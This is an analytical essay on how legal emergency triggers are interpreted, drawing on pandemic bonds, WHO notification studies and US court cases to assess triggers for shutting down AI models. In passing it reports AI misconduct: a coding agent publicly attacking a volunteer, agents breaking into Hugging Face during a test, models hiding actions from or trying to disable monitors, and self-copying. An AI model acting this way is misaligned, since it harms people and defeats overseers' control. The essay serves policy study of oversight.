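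The trigger failed more plainly when Ebola returned in 2018. The outbreak killed almost 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but it did not spread far enough or fast enough to meet the conditions, so the bonds paid nothing. Money did arrive from the same facility's donor-funded "cash window", which paid out $61.4 million in 2018 and 2019 because the steering body could release it at its discretion.

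Even the numerical conditions needed interpretation. For Ebola, the bonds required at least 20 deaths in each of two countries, and investors asked whether bodies carried across a border would count. The number was precise, but "deaths in each country" still left a question open, as Waismann's argument would lead us to expect.

These complicated conditions may have been needed to attract investors. Olga Jonas, an economist who spent more than three decades at the Bank, argued that the bonds could do so only if a payout was unlikely (quoted in GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*). Meenan is less sure that investors asked for the condition on growth, but agrees that it made a payout less likely and the insurance therefore cheaper. He adds that if reported cases had followed a slightly different path, COVID-19 itself might not have triggered the bonds. Donors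 paid $107.2 million in premiums. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study of four ways of financing the response to epidemics, including this facility, concluded that design flaws and trade-offs had kept them from delivering what they promised.

Poor countries received more from the bonds and swaps than donors had paid for them, as the Bank's president could still point out, but this is better evidence about the price of the insurance than about whether the trigger fired at the right time. In March 2020, lawyers at one firm suggested dropping automatic triggers and letting investors vote on when to release the money. That would have returned the decision to human judgement, and the investors making it would have lost money by voting for release.

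### The official who did the sums

In 1985 the US Congress tried to control its own spending with a formula. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, whose full title includes the words "Emergency Deficit Control", set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the maximum, the act required automatic spending cuts, half of them in defence.

Two budget directors, one for the president and one for Congress, would estimate the deficit and calculate the cuts. The Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, would review their figures and send the president a report. The president would then have to order exactly the cuts in that report.

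Congress had the power to remove the Comptroller General, and the Constitution does not let Congress keep that kind of control over someone who executes the laws. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the Comptroller General's job under the Act was only mechanical and so didn't amount to executing the law. The Comptroller General had to exercise judgement about the facts and interpret the Act to determine which calculations it required. Chief Justice Burger wrote that interpreting a statute to implement it is "the very essence" of executing the law.

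The Court was deciding which branch of government could control an official, so its ruling does not show that formulas in general require judgement. The Act's formula required it because it used next year's deficit, which depends on growth, unemployment and interest rates that nobody yet knows. Two honest economists could apply the formula and disagree about whether any cuts were required. A formula that added up last year's spending would have left less to judge.

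The case matters for AI triggers because whoever applied the formula still had a great deal of power. Once their report arrived, the president had no choice but to act on it. In 1987 Congress gave the final calculation to the president's own budget director. This solved the constitutional problem, but the director worked for someone who might prefer an optimistic forecast. A legislature that makes a response automatic should therefore choose the person who does the measuring as carefully as it would choose a minister.

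### Counting to 10²⁶

For AI, a popular proxy is the computing used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred million billion billion. (The July text prints this as 10✖26, which is literally 260. No official would read it that way, but ruling out that reading takes some judgement.) The number determines which models the Commerce Secretary has power over, but the Secretary must still find an imminent catastrophic risk before using that power. A legislature could avoid the need for that finding by making the number itself the trigger, so that any model above it had to stay offline until inspectors had examined it.

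A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used to train a model by multiplying its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, so later training could take it over. The bill also counts fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and any "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

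It is less clear whether the "original training run" includes computing used to generate training data with an older model, or long runs that the developer abandoned before the successful one. Or suppose a student downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and fine-tunes it for an afternoon. On one reading, the altered model exceeds the threshold because its total includes the original training, though the student contributed almost none of that total.

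These doubts are mostly about meaning, and the U.S. House of Representatives could settle many of them with a page of counting rules. Auditors could check a developer's records. A developer can also estimate how much computing a model will use before the model exists, which isn't possible with tests of dangerous abilities, so a regulator could require precautions from the first day of training.

The greater difficulty is that the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, but developers keep finding methods that achieve the same results with less. Two models may be trained with the same amount of computing even if only one developer removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data. The training total also stays the same if a developer later makes a model more capable by giving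 it better tools or more time to work on each problem, or if a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards.

The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review the number at least every two years, taking into account advances in efficiency, and aim to cover only the models that present catastrophic risk. To choose the number well, the Under Secretary would therefore have to judge which models are dangerous, and the number was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

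The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the number but not lower it. Raising it might make sense if models just above 10²⁶ turned out to be harmless, but it is odd to rule out lowering it, since greater efficiency is a reason to do so. If somebody trained a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the Act.

A published number also gives people a reason to stay just below it. Stock exchanges have worried about the opposite problem, a "magnet effect" in which traders rush to sell as the market approaches a halt. An advisory committee thought there was some evidence of this in China. The Working Group found none in March 2020, when the index fell past the 7 per cent line to several different levels and, on another day, recovered after falling about 6 per cent. The amount of computing used in training may be easier to manipulate than a share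 index, because a single developer decides when to stop. A developer who stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ complies with the rule but makes the public hardly any safer.

### One alarm in 22

A better proxy would misfire less often, but even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if emergencies are rare. Suppose a system monitors AI models for unusual events, such as connections to computers they have never used before. One such event in 1,000 is a real emergency. The trigger catches 95 per cent of real emergencies and misfires on 2 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 events, we would expect these results:

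| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about one in 22, are real. The trigger rarely misclassifies an event, but there are so many harmless events that false alarms on 2 per cent of them far outnumber the real emergencies.

Even if the trigger caught every real emergency, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. Reducing misfires from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would help much more, since about one alarm in three would then be real. But designers often reduce misfires by making a trigger less sensitive, which may cause it to miss more emergencies. The exchanges faced this choice after 1997, when they raised the levels to avoid unnecessary halts, and the trigger did not fire in 2010.

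The result also depends on how common emergencies are. If one event in 100 were a real emergency, about one in three of the same trigger's alarms would be right. Nobody knows the true rate for AI, so even with excellent test results, a buyer cannot tell how often the trigger's alarms will be right.

A human check can help a great deal here. Suppose an official examines each alarm and makes mistakes at the same rates as the machine, but independently of it. The official would confirm about 90 of the real emergencies and only 40 of the false alarms, so about seven in ten confirmed alarms would be real. But assuming independence is optimistic. The official may be looking at the same misleading logs, and may check less carefully after dismissing twenty-one alarms.

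### When there is no time to deliberate

Checking takes time, which an automatic trigger is supposed to save. The trigger produces about 21 false alarms for each real emergency it catches, and whether that is acceptable depends on what each alarm does. If every alarm pauses a model for fifteen minutes, the false ones cause a little over five hours of downtime in total. If every alarm takes a model offline for thirty days, as the minister could do under the invented statute, they cause nearly 21 months.

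An automatic response is easiest to justify when it is short and easy to reverse. If a monitor detected a model copying itself to an outside server, a statute could require an immediate fifteen-minute pause and let the minister extend it only after making a finding. Under OpenAI's thirty-minute deadline, by contrast, the model keeps running while staff investigate, which may be too long if a malfunction can spread through a network in five minutes.

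Some models cannot safely stop even for a few minutes. An automatic pause would interrupt a hospital's half-finished transfer of patient records just as it would interrupt an attack. Drafters could exempt hospitals, but then someone would have to decide which systems belong to a hospital, and a dangerous model might be running on one of them.

Somebody will therefore want the power to override the trigger. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption* (2020) describes discretionary powers to stop trading that exist alongside the automatic halts, so officials can act even if an index has not fallen far enough to trigger one. The European Union's AI Act also combines a number with discretion. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can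 designate models below that threshold. The threshold determines who has to make the case, but someone still has to judge whether the model poses systemic risk.

If someone, such as a minister, has the power to cancel an automatic pause and chooses not to, they are responsible for its continuing, much as if they had ordered it. If no one has that power, a pause triggered by a false alarm has to run its full length, which people will accept for fifteen minutes but probably not for thirty days.

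Judgement can also come after a trigger fires. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts of March 2020 began. The exchanges have since proposed a rule that would require them to send the SEC an analysis and recommendations after every market-wide halt. Such a review comes too late to help anyone the halt harmed, but it can lead to a better threshold for future halts.

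Besides speed, an automatic trigger offers some protection against abuse. A minister who dislikes a company cannot make the S&P 500 fall by 7 per cent, and cannot ignore the fall because a friend would lose money. Schauer points out that the words of a rule can settle a case even when the result is bad, and some bad results may be worth accepting to keep the minister out of the decision. The people who choose the number know less about the emergency than the minister will, but they are also less likely to know whose model it will stop. This protection would disappear if someone could change the number during the emergency. The FRONTIER Act would prevent that for its computing threshold by delaying any new number for at least 180 days after its publication.

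## How consistently is the same trigger applied?

Everyone who looks up the S&P 500 will agree on whether it has fallen by 7 per cent. Most proposed AI triggers use words such as "concealment" or "imminent", and two officials may apply the same word to the same case and reach different findings. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving many officials identical cases, and they have done so much more thoroughly for epidemics than for AI.

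### One decision tree, 142 countries

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with more than 190 parties, require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern". Annex 2 of the treaty contains a decision tree for this. A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification. For most other events, officials have to answer the four questions in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*:

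1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government must notify WHO if it answers yes to any two of the four questions. That threshold is fixed, so the judgement lies in answering the questions. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*, a country has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it.

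In late 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, sent ten short invented events to the national offices responsible for these notifications. Offices in 142 countries replied, 74 per cent of those invited. For each event, the offices answered the four questions and decided whether the treaty required notification, using only the information in the description. Seven international experts did the same exercise separately. If at least five of them gave the same answer, the researchers treated it as the standard.

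On six of the events, between 76 and 91 per cent of the offices agreed that notification was required. On the other four, the most common answer got 54 to 60 per cent. The median share for the most common answer across all ten events was 78 per cent. If 78 per cent of officials give one answer and 22 per cent the other, two officials picked at random will agree about 66 per cent of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). With a split of 55 to 45, they will agree about half the time, which is roughly what random answers would produce.

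The offices were much better at recognising events that needed notification than events that didn't. The typical office agreed with the experts on four of the five events the experts would have notified, but on only two of the four they would not have. (The experts disagreed about the tenth.) Haustein and colleagues were not very worried about this, because unnecessary notifications do little harm while there are few of them.

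One of the ten events was a case of wild-type polio, which the annex lists by name. No event got more than 91 per cent agreement, so at least 9 per cent of the offices did not say that polio required notification. The term "wild-type polio" is clear, so these offices made a mistake, perhaps because the survey asked the four questions about every event, even though the annex makes them unnecessary for polio. People can disagree even about a case in the core of a rule, so disagreement alone does not show that the rule left the case open.

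Nearly two-thirds of the offices also broke the two-answer rule at least once, usually, it seems, by answering yes to two or more questions and then deciding that the event did not require notification. The experts never broke the rule, but breaking it brought the offices closer to the experts' conclusions. If the offices had followed it strictly, the typical office would have agreed with the experts on only one of the four events that did not need notification. The officials had apparently answered yes too readily and then corrected for it by ignoring the rule. Anyone who checked only whether they had followed the procedure would have counted some of their better decisions as mistakes.

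Agreement with the experts was higher in offices that used the annex more often, as we would expect if judgement improves with practice. It was also higher in offices in richer countries. But the two factors together explained only 15 per cent of the variation, and over half of those who replied used the annex less than once a month.

A survey can't reproduce a real outbreak, in which facts arrive gradually and ministers worry about tourism. The respondents may also have thought that a needless notification would look better than a missed one. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, a later study of the same kind of office, 76 per cent of the offices that had reported an event said they based the decision mostly or completely on the annex. This suggests the wording matters in practice, although people may overstate how closely they follow official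 guidance.

### Disagreement about the facts and about the fit

All 142 offices had the same description of each event, so their disagreements can't be due to some offices having better laboratory results. This makes it easier to separate doubts about what happened from doubts about whether the trigger's wording covers it.

One event was an outbreak of a bacterium, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, that resisted every available antibiotic. Most officials thought it serious, so the decision depended on whether it was "unusual or unexpected". Such an outbreak was unusual at the time, but doctors have expected resistance to spread for years, so two officials could know everything about the bacterium and still answer differently. Another was a moderate rise in dengue fever, where officials disagreed about whether the impact was serious. "Serious" is a vague word, and Haustein and colleagues thought that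 only a numerical threshold would produce complete agreement. A third was an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which hardly ever infects people. The annex does not make clear how its questions apply to animal diseases, though an added sentence could probably fix that.

The offices disagreed most often on the question about international spread. They split almost evenly on ten of the 36 answers about the individual criteria, and five of those ten concerned this question. In one event, a disease resembling SARS had killed health workers. Some officials may have thought the risk of spread was significant because such a virus could travel around the world, while others may have thought that nothing suggested it was about to. The examples in the annex support the second reading. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "present or impending" raises much the same difficulty.

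Part of this is still a disagreement about facts, because the risk of spread depends on what the virus will do. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, used hindsight to address this uncertainty. One investigator applied the annex to 175 real events involving emerging diseases, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged how each event had turned out.

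The annex would have required notification of 124 events. These included 44 of the 46 events that the experts thought were of international concern, and the other 80 were false alarms.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' verdicts 96 per cent of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81 per cent on international spread. They matched 58 per cent of the time on whether an event was unusual and just under 50 per cent on whether it was serious, about the same as a coin toss. In hindsight, an investigator can check whether a disease crossed a border, whether a government closed an airport and how many people died, but must still judge whether that many deaths was serious. So part of the difference is probably due to disagreement about whether an event fits the criterion. Another part may arise because few outbreaks lead to travel restrictions, so an investigator who always answered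 no on that criterion would usually be right.

### Declaring an international emergency

After a government notifies WHO of an event, its Director-General decides whether the event is an international emergency, normally with advice from a committee of outside experts. Under the treaty, the event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

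Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, read all 66 statements that these committees had issued about nine health events since 2007. The committees had applied all three parts inconsistently:

- **Extraordinary event.** The committees counted gaps in knowledge about H1N1 influenza and Zika towards calling those events extraordinary. They never called the outbreaks of MERS or COVID-19 extraordinary, although both involved new viruses about which scientists also knew little.
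- **International spread.** Some statements treated a risk of spread as enough, while others seemed to require that the disease had already spread. The committee on polio cited the pilgrimage to Mecca as a reason for concern about spread, but the committee on MERS did not.
- **Coordinated response.** Some committees asked whether the outbreak needed international help. In May 2018, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the committee seemed to ask whether it needed more help than it was already getting.

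The committee that recommended declaring an emergency over Zika in February 2016 did not mention any of the three parts in its first statement. A few months later, another committee recommended against declaring one over yellow fever, although it thought the disease could spread internationally and that more international support was needed.

These comparisons are worrying, but they show inconsistency in the published reasons more clearly than in the decisions. Mullen and colleagues left out the press conferences, and a committee may have reasoned more carefully in private than it wrote afterwards. No two outbreaks are identical, so a committee can treat two differently without contradicting itself. In the 2009 survey, by contrast, every official was given the same ten events.

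A later Ebola outbreak in Congo comes closer to a controlled comparison, because one committee met repeatedly about one outbreak. At its third meeting, in June 2019, the committee called the event extraordinary and acknowledged that the disease had spread to Uganda, but advised against declaring an emergency. It reversed this advice in July, after a case appeared in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people. The facts had changed, but *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a study of 101 committee statements up to November 2023, points out that the committee gave other reasons too. In June it had argued that WHO's formal recommendations would not improve the response, but in July it hoped a declaration would make the world "take notice and redouble our efforts".

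Neither consideration is part of the definition. The committee was asking whether a declaration would help, and the answer affected its finding. This is understandable, because a declaration can bring money and attention, and can also lead other countries to close their borders. But an interpreter who works this way will make different findings on similar facts whenever the likely consequences differ. The word "may" in the invented shutdown statute reduces this pressure, because it lets the minister make a finding without issuing an order.

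Members of the 2022 mpox committee openly disagreed about whether the same facts met the definition of an emergency. According to the same study, the committee was the first to discuss all three parts of the definition explicitly. Its members knew that few patients were severely ill, but also that the disease was spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak. At first they recommended against declaring an emergency. The committee was still divided after a second meeting in July, but the Director-General declared an emergency. No Director-General had overruled a committee on this question before.

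The members and the Director-General had seen largely the same evidence, so missing information probably does not explain the disagreement. They may have disagreed about whether the outbreak would grow, about whether a fast-moving but mostly mild disease was "extraordinary", or both. Better statements help readers tell these explanations apart. Statements have averaged 2,992 words since COVID-19 began, up from 1,020 before, and the added detail made the disagreement easier to see but did not resolve it.

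On 17 May 2026 the WHO Director-General declared an emergency over an outbreak of Ebola in Congo and Uganda before convening a committee. WHO (2026) quotes him as saying that no Director-General had done this before. He had consulted the two countries' health ministers and cited the need for urgent action. The statement from WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) came out five days later.

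In the same month, a rare hantavirus infected at least eleven people on a cruise ship and killed three, but WHO declared no emergency. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares the two outbreaks. Early figures suggested that they were about equally deadly, since 80 of the 246 people with suspected Ebola had died. The decisions can still be consistent, because the definition's criteria include spread and the need for an international response, and Ebola passes between people far more easily than hantavirus usually does. This strain of Ebola also had no proven vaccine. Craig and colleagues add that Ebola carries emotional and political weight from the 2014–16 epidemic, which is plausible, but they do not show that this affected the decision. Critics of an AI finding would likewise have to compare more than the harm, since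 two models might cause equal losses when only one had concealed anything from its monitors.

### Ten AI incidents

For AI the best evidence so far is much thinner. Gomez and colleagues built their criteria partly from WHO's decision tree and from rules for banks. They ask eight questions, in this order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often do?
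3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed yet.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require several countries to work together?
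7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Five of the ten incidents warranted an international response: a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that used Claude, sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two others warranted only an alert, and three warranted neither.

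Some of these results involve judgements that another team might have made differently. In one incident, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The team classified this as loss of control, and the third question makes loss of control by the developer a reason to escalate at once. Yet the incident got only an alert. That may be justified, because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, and it is hard to say that a developer has lost control without knowing who the developer is. But a less cautious assessor could have escalated despite the missing information.

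The deepfakes raise a different problem, because the result depended on the authors' judgement rather than on the descriptions in the severity scale. The authors report that this incident escalated because it passed the severity test, which requires level 4, although the written scale did not rate any single kind of harm involved that high. A single image might score 2 or 3, but Grok's users were producing about 6,700 an hour at the peak, and the authors judged that the whole pattern reached level 4 or 5. Most people would agree with them.

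Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with two laws that require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", which are roughly theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues found four reasons rules like these would miss incidents.

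First, AI emergency triggers usually apply only after harm has occurred. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may discover the theft at once but never learn what the thief did with them. On the paper's reading of SB 53, only the clause on deception applies before anyone has been harmed. By contrast, WHO's rule for smallpox applies after a single case.

A second reason is that the laws assess incidents one at a time, which hides harms that are small individually but large together. European financial regulations already require banks to add up computer failures that share a cause.

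Some thresholds are also hard to test. A developer's engineers cannot easily tell from their logs whether they have infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53, by contrast, uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, more than fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage. Those are easy to check, but a breach that seriously distressed 10,000 people would not meet them. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest choosing measurable substitutes for the legal phrases before an incident occurs. These would have the usual weaknesses of proxy triggers.

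Finally, some harms are ongoing, with no clear starting date. OpenAI has estimated that hundreds of thousands of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of serious mental distress, such as psychosis or mania. Because this harm is always present in many countries, a trigger that requires severe harm in several countries would either fire permanently or never fire. One proposal is to set a normal level and respond when the rate rises well above it, as banks do with fraud. That requires agreed categories and continuous data, which do not exist yet. Someone would also have to decide how much distress is normal, and a developer whose rate was already high would benefit from setting that level high.

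These four failures are different from inconsistency. Every official could apply SB 53's billion-dollar threshold in the same way and still miss the same incident.

The study cannot show how consistently officials would apply the criteria, because the people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents and assessed them. They acknowledge that other assessors might have made some of the judgement calls differently. Measuring consistency would require many assessors to judge the same files independently, as the health officials did. Such a test would have a modest cost, and a government considering an emergency trigger for AI would learn a lot by running it before the trigger became law.

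### Words, purposes and machines

Ordinary people also differ over whether to follow a rule's words or its purpose, depending partly on the circumstances in which they judge. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, ran experiments based on the dispute between Hart and Fuller. They described cases in which someone had broken the words of a rule without defeating its purpose, or the reverse, and asked participants whether the person had violated the rule. Both the words and the purpose influenced the answers, but the words had more influence. Purpose mattered more under conditions that favoured spontaneous judgement, and the words mattered more under conditions that encouraged analysis.

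If officials behave like the participants, a minister deciding at midnight may extend a trigger to a dangerous model that its words don't cover, while a court reading the same words ten days later may not, even with the same evidence and legal training. That is a reason to have the later review, but it also means that a reversal would not prove the minister acted in bad faith. However, the participants were judging simple rules with nothing at stake, so ministers may not behave the same way.

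Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found the same general preference for a rule's literal wording across fifteen countries, though its strength varied. The preference was stronger among legal experts than among other people. In one experiment, pairs of participants had an incentive to give matching answers without communicating. This pushed them further towards the literal meaning, which was the obvious answer to coordinate on, whether or not it was the better reading.

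These differences might remain even if a government had an AI system read the trigger. Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, imagines a robot that enforces Hart's rule against vehicles in a park. A group arrives on almost identical small mopeds. The robot sends away the ones it classifies as vehicles with 50.01 per cent confidence and ignores the ones at 49.99 per cent. The difference in confidence might come from their colour.

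Tests of real language models have found a related weakness. Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, found that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation depended heavily on how he phrased the question, which model he used and how he processed its output. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, also found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that models' answers matched human judgements only weakly or moderately. Newer models may well be more consistent. But while the problem lasts, an official who wants a particular finding could try several phrasings and publish only the one that produced it.

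The legislature could prevent that by specifying the model and the exact question in the statute. The answers might then be very consistent, but a mistake would recur in every similar case. When a hundred officials judge separately, some are likely to notice the mistake.

### Would agreement show that a finding was right?

Under Schmitt's 1912 test, a finding is correct if another trained official would have made it too. The 2009 survey comes close to applying that test directly. Notification would pass the test for six of the ten events. The test gives almost no guidance on the other four, because another official would have been nearly as likely to reach the opposite finding.

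Agreement among officials can be good evidence that a finding is right if each official is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose seven officials each have a 70 per cent chance of judging a case correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 87 per cent of the time. But if misleading wording reduces each official's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only 29 per cent of the time, and adding more officials will reduce that figure further. Something similar may have happened in the survey. On at least one event, only 42 per cent of the offices agreed with the experts that no notification was necessary.

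The calculation also depends on the officials making their mistakes independently. They will not if all seven read the same summary from the developer and it leaves out the model's second attempt to disable its monitor.

It is also hard to say what would make the experts right. Five out of seven was a convention the researchers chose, and the panel reached no clear view on nine of the 36 answers about individual criteria. On foot-and-mouth disease, 78 per cent of the offices favoured notification while the experts were divided. We could call the offices right because there were more of them, or withhold judgement because the experts disagreed, but to decide whether the annex covers an animal disease we have to look at its wording and purpose. Edelstein and colleagues had the advantage of hindsight, but they too acknowledged that their experts' verdicts were not definitive.

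Two officials can make opposite findings about a disputable case, such as the hospital records, without either being mistaken, because both findings may fit inside Kelsen's frame. But it is unfair if one company has to take its model offline and another in the same position does not, so consistency matters even where there is no single right answer. Officials can achieve it by publishing the first decision and following it in later cases, unless someone shows that it was a bad one.

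A government could also record disagreement before anyone has an incentive to hide it. Several officials could read the same file and write down their findings separately, before they discuss the case or advise the minister. Each could note any doubts about the facts, the meaning of the trigger's words, or whether those words apply to the facts. If the officials split almost evenly over whether the words apply, a later reviewer will have trouble calling the minister's finding a mistake. If nine out of ten thought that the model had not resisted and the minister found that it had, the minister should have to explain what they missed.

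## Can courts and other checks hold the interpreter to the trigger?

In most democracies, a minister who has to explain an emergency finding will eventually have to explain it to a judge. American courts have argued for two centuries about how closely judges should review such findings. Most of the leading cases involve soldiers, because Congress wrote triggers for calling out troops long before anyone considered triggers for shutting down AI models.

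### The militiaman who stayed at home

In 1795 Congress let the president call out the state militias whenever the country was invaded or "in imminent danger of invasion". President Madison used this power in the War of 1812. Jacob Mott, a private in the New York militia, refused to turn out in 1814. A court martial fined him $96, and when a deputy marshal named Martin seized his goods to pay the fine, Mott sued to get them back. The first of his nineteen objections was that nobody had alleged that the president had found an invasion or a danger of one.

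Mott lost in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, Justice Joseph Story accepted that Congress had given the president only a limited power. But he held that the president alone, not every officer and militiaman who received an order, could judge whether there was a danger of invasion, and that the president's decision was "conclusive upon all other persons". He reasoned that an army cannot wait while each soldier makes up his own mind. He thought elections and a watchful Congress were the remedy if a president abused the power.

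Story did not consider a third possibility, that soldiers obey at once and a judge examines the finding afterwards. Such a review would hardly have delayed the defence of New York, since Mott's case reached the Supreme Court more than twelve years after he stayed at home. Story might have replied that militiamen would be slower to turn out if they expected a judge to excuse them later. An AI statute can address this worry by making the developer obey first and complain afterwards, as both of the 2026 bills do.

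Story also relied on a rule that if a statute lets someone act on "his own opinion of certain facts", that person is the only judge of those facts. But the 1795 Act mentioned the president's judgement only in letting him call out as many men "as he may judge necessary". The condition for calling them out was that the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion. Story could have inferred that Congress left only the numbers to the president's judgement, and that others could also judge whether the condition was met. Drafters who want judges to review the finding under an AI trigger should say so in the text, because a court may treat silence as giving the interpreter the final decision.

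### The governor and the oil wells

In 1931 Ross Sterling, the governor of Texas, declared martial law in the East Texas oil field and used the National Guard to limit oil production. A federal court found that there had been no riot or uprising, and in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) the Supreme Court ruled against him.

Chief Justice Hughes repeated Story's view in *Martin v. Mott* that an executive's decision to call out troops is conclusive, but he denied that this protects everything the executive does next. He allowed a "permitted range of honest judgment" about "the measures to be taken", and limiting the output of peaceful oil wells fell outside it. The governor could decide that he needed soldiers, but he could not use that decision to run the oil industry. This removes one premise of the argument for a sovereign interpreter, that there is no limit on what the interpreter may do,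 but the finding itself remains almost as final as before.

### "Unable with the regular forces"

A law descended from the 1795 Act lets the president call a state's National Guard into federal service in case of invasion or rebellion, or when he "is unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". In 2025 President Trump relied on it to send troops to Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, and California, Oregon and Illinois each sued.

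In the California case, *Newsom v. Trump*, the government argued that no court could review the president's finding. The Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed because Congress had listed conditions and had not made the president the sole judge of them. But the judges thought *Martin v. Mott* still required great deference, so they asked only whether the finding was "a colorable assessment of the facts and law" within the range of honest judgement. "Colorable" means roughly that someone could make a respectable case for it. The Ninth Circuit took the phrase about honest judgement from *Sterling*, which had applied it to the governor's measures, and extended it to the finding.

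The judges were less deferential about the word "unable". The trial judge had thought that a president is unable to execute the laws only if something prevents him almost completely, while the government's reading required only minor interference. The Ninth Circuit rejected both readings. It reasoned that any invasion or rebellion stops the president from executing some laws, so if minor interference were enough, Congress would not have needed to list invasion and rebellion separately. But it did not specify how much obstruction is enough. Protesters had thrown concrete at federal officers and used large rubbish containers to ram the entrance to a federal garage, and the judges held that this gave the president a colorable basis for his finding. In Kelsen's terms, they narrowed the frame by ruling out the readings at both extremes, and let the president choose within what remained.

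In *Oregon v. Trump* (October 2025), Judge Karin Immergut applied the same deferential test to Portland, where protests had been small for weeks. She held that the president's determination was "simply untethered to the facts". A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel suspended her order by a vote of two to one. A majority of the full court then voted to rehear the case and threw out the panel's decision.

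The case about Chicago reached the Supreme Court, which decided *Trump v. Illinois* on 23 December 2025. The justices focused on what "regular forces" meant and hardly discussed whether the protests were serious enough. The government said the phrase meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, but the Court concluded that it probably meant the regular army. On that reading, the president would have to be unable to execute the laws with the army. Another statute usually forbids the army to execute laws at all, so he could seldom use this trigger. The Court kept the troops off the streets on that ground, but its ruling was only preliminary, and it expressly left open whether judges may review a president's findings under this or any other statute.

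Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the result for a simpler reason. The trigger depended on whether the president was unable to execute the laws with the army. As far as Kavanaugh could see, the president had not considered this, and had determined only that he was unable to execute them with civilian officers. Kavanaugh added that a president who did consider it would have great discretion in deciding.

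Courts have thus been bolder about what a trigger means than about whether it applies. This makes sense because judges interpret statutes every day and need no secret evidence to do it. A court could decide whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers a model that OpenAI has not released without seeing any logs. It would be much more hesitant to decide whether the agents broke into Hugging Face as a separate goal or as part of trying to do well in their test. So judicial review is likely to help least with the pure application problem.

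Neither side in *Trump v. Illinois* had asked for the reading that decided the case. As Justice Alito complained in his dissent, Illinois had agreed with the government in the lower courts that the phrase meant civilian officers. According to Law Dork, the six justices who rejected that reading adopted an argument from an outside brief by Marty Lederman, a law professor. Alito had a point, because courts normally decide between the parties' arguments. In a dispute about an AI trigger, though, the government and a developer that wants government contracts may both have reasons to agree on a misreading. Letting outsiders file briefs is an easy way to guard against that.

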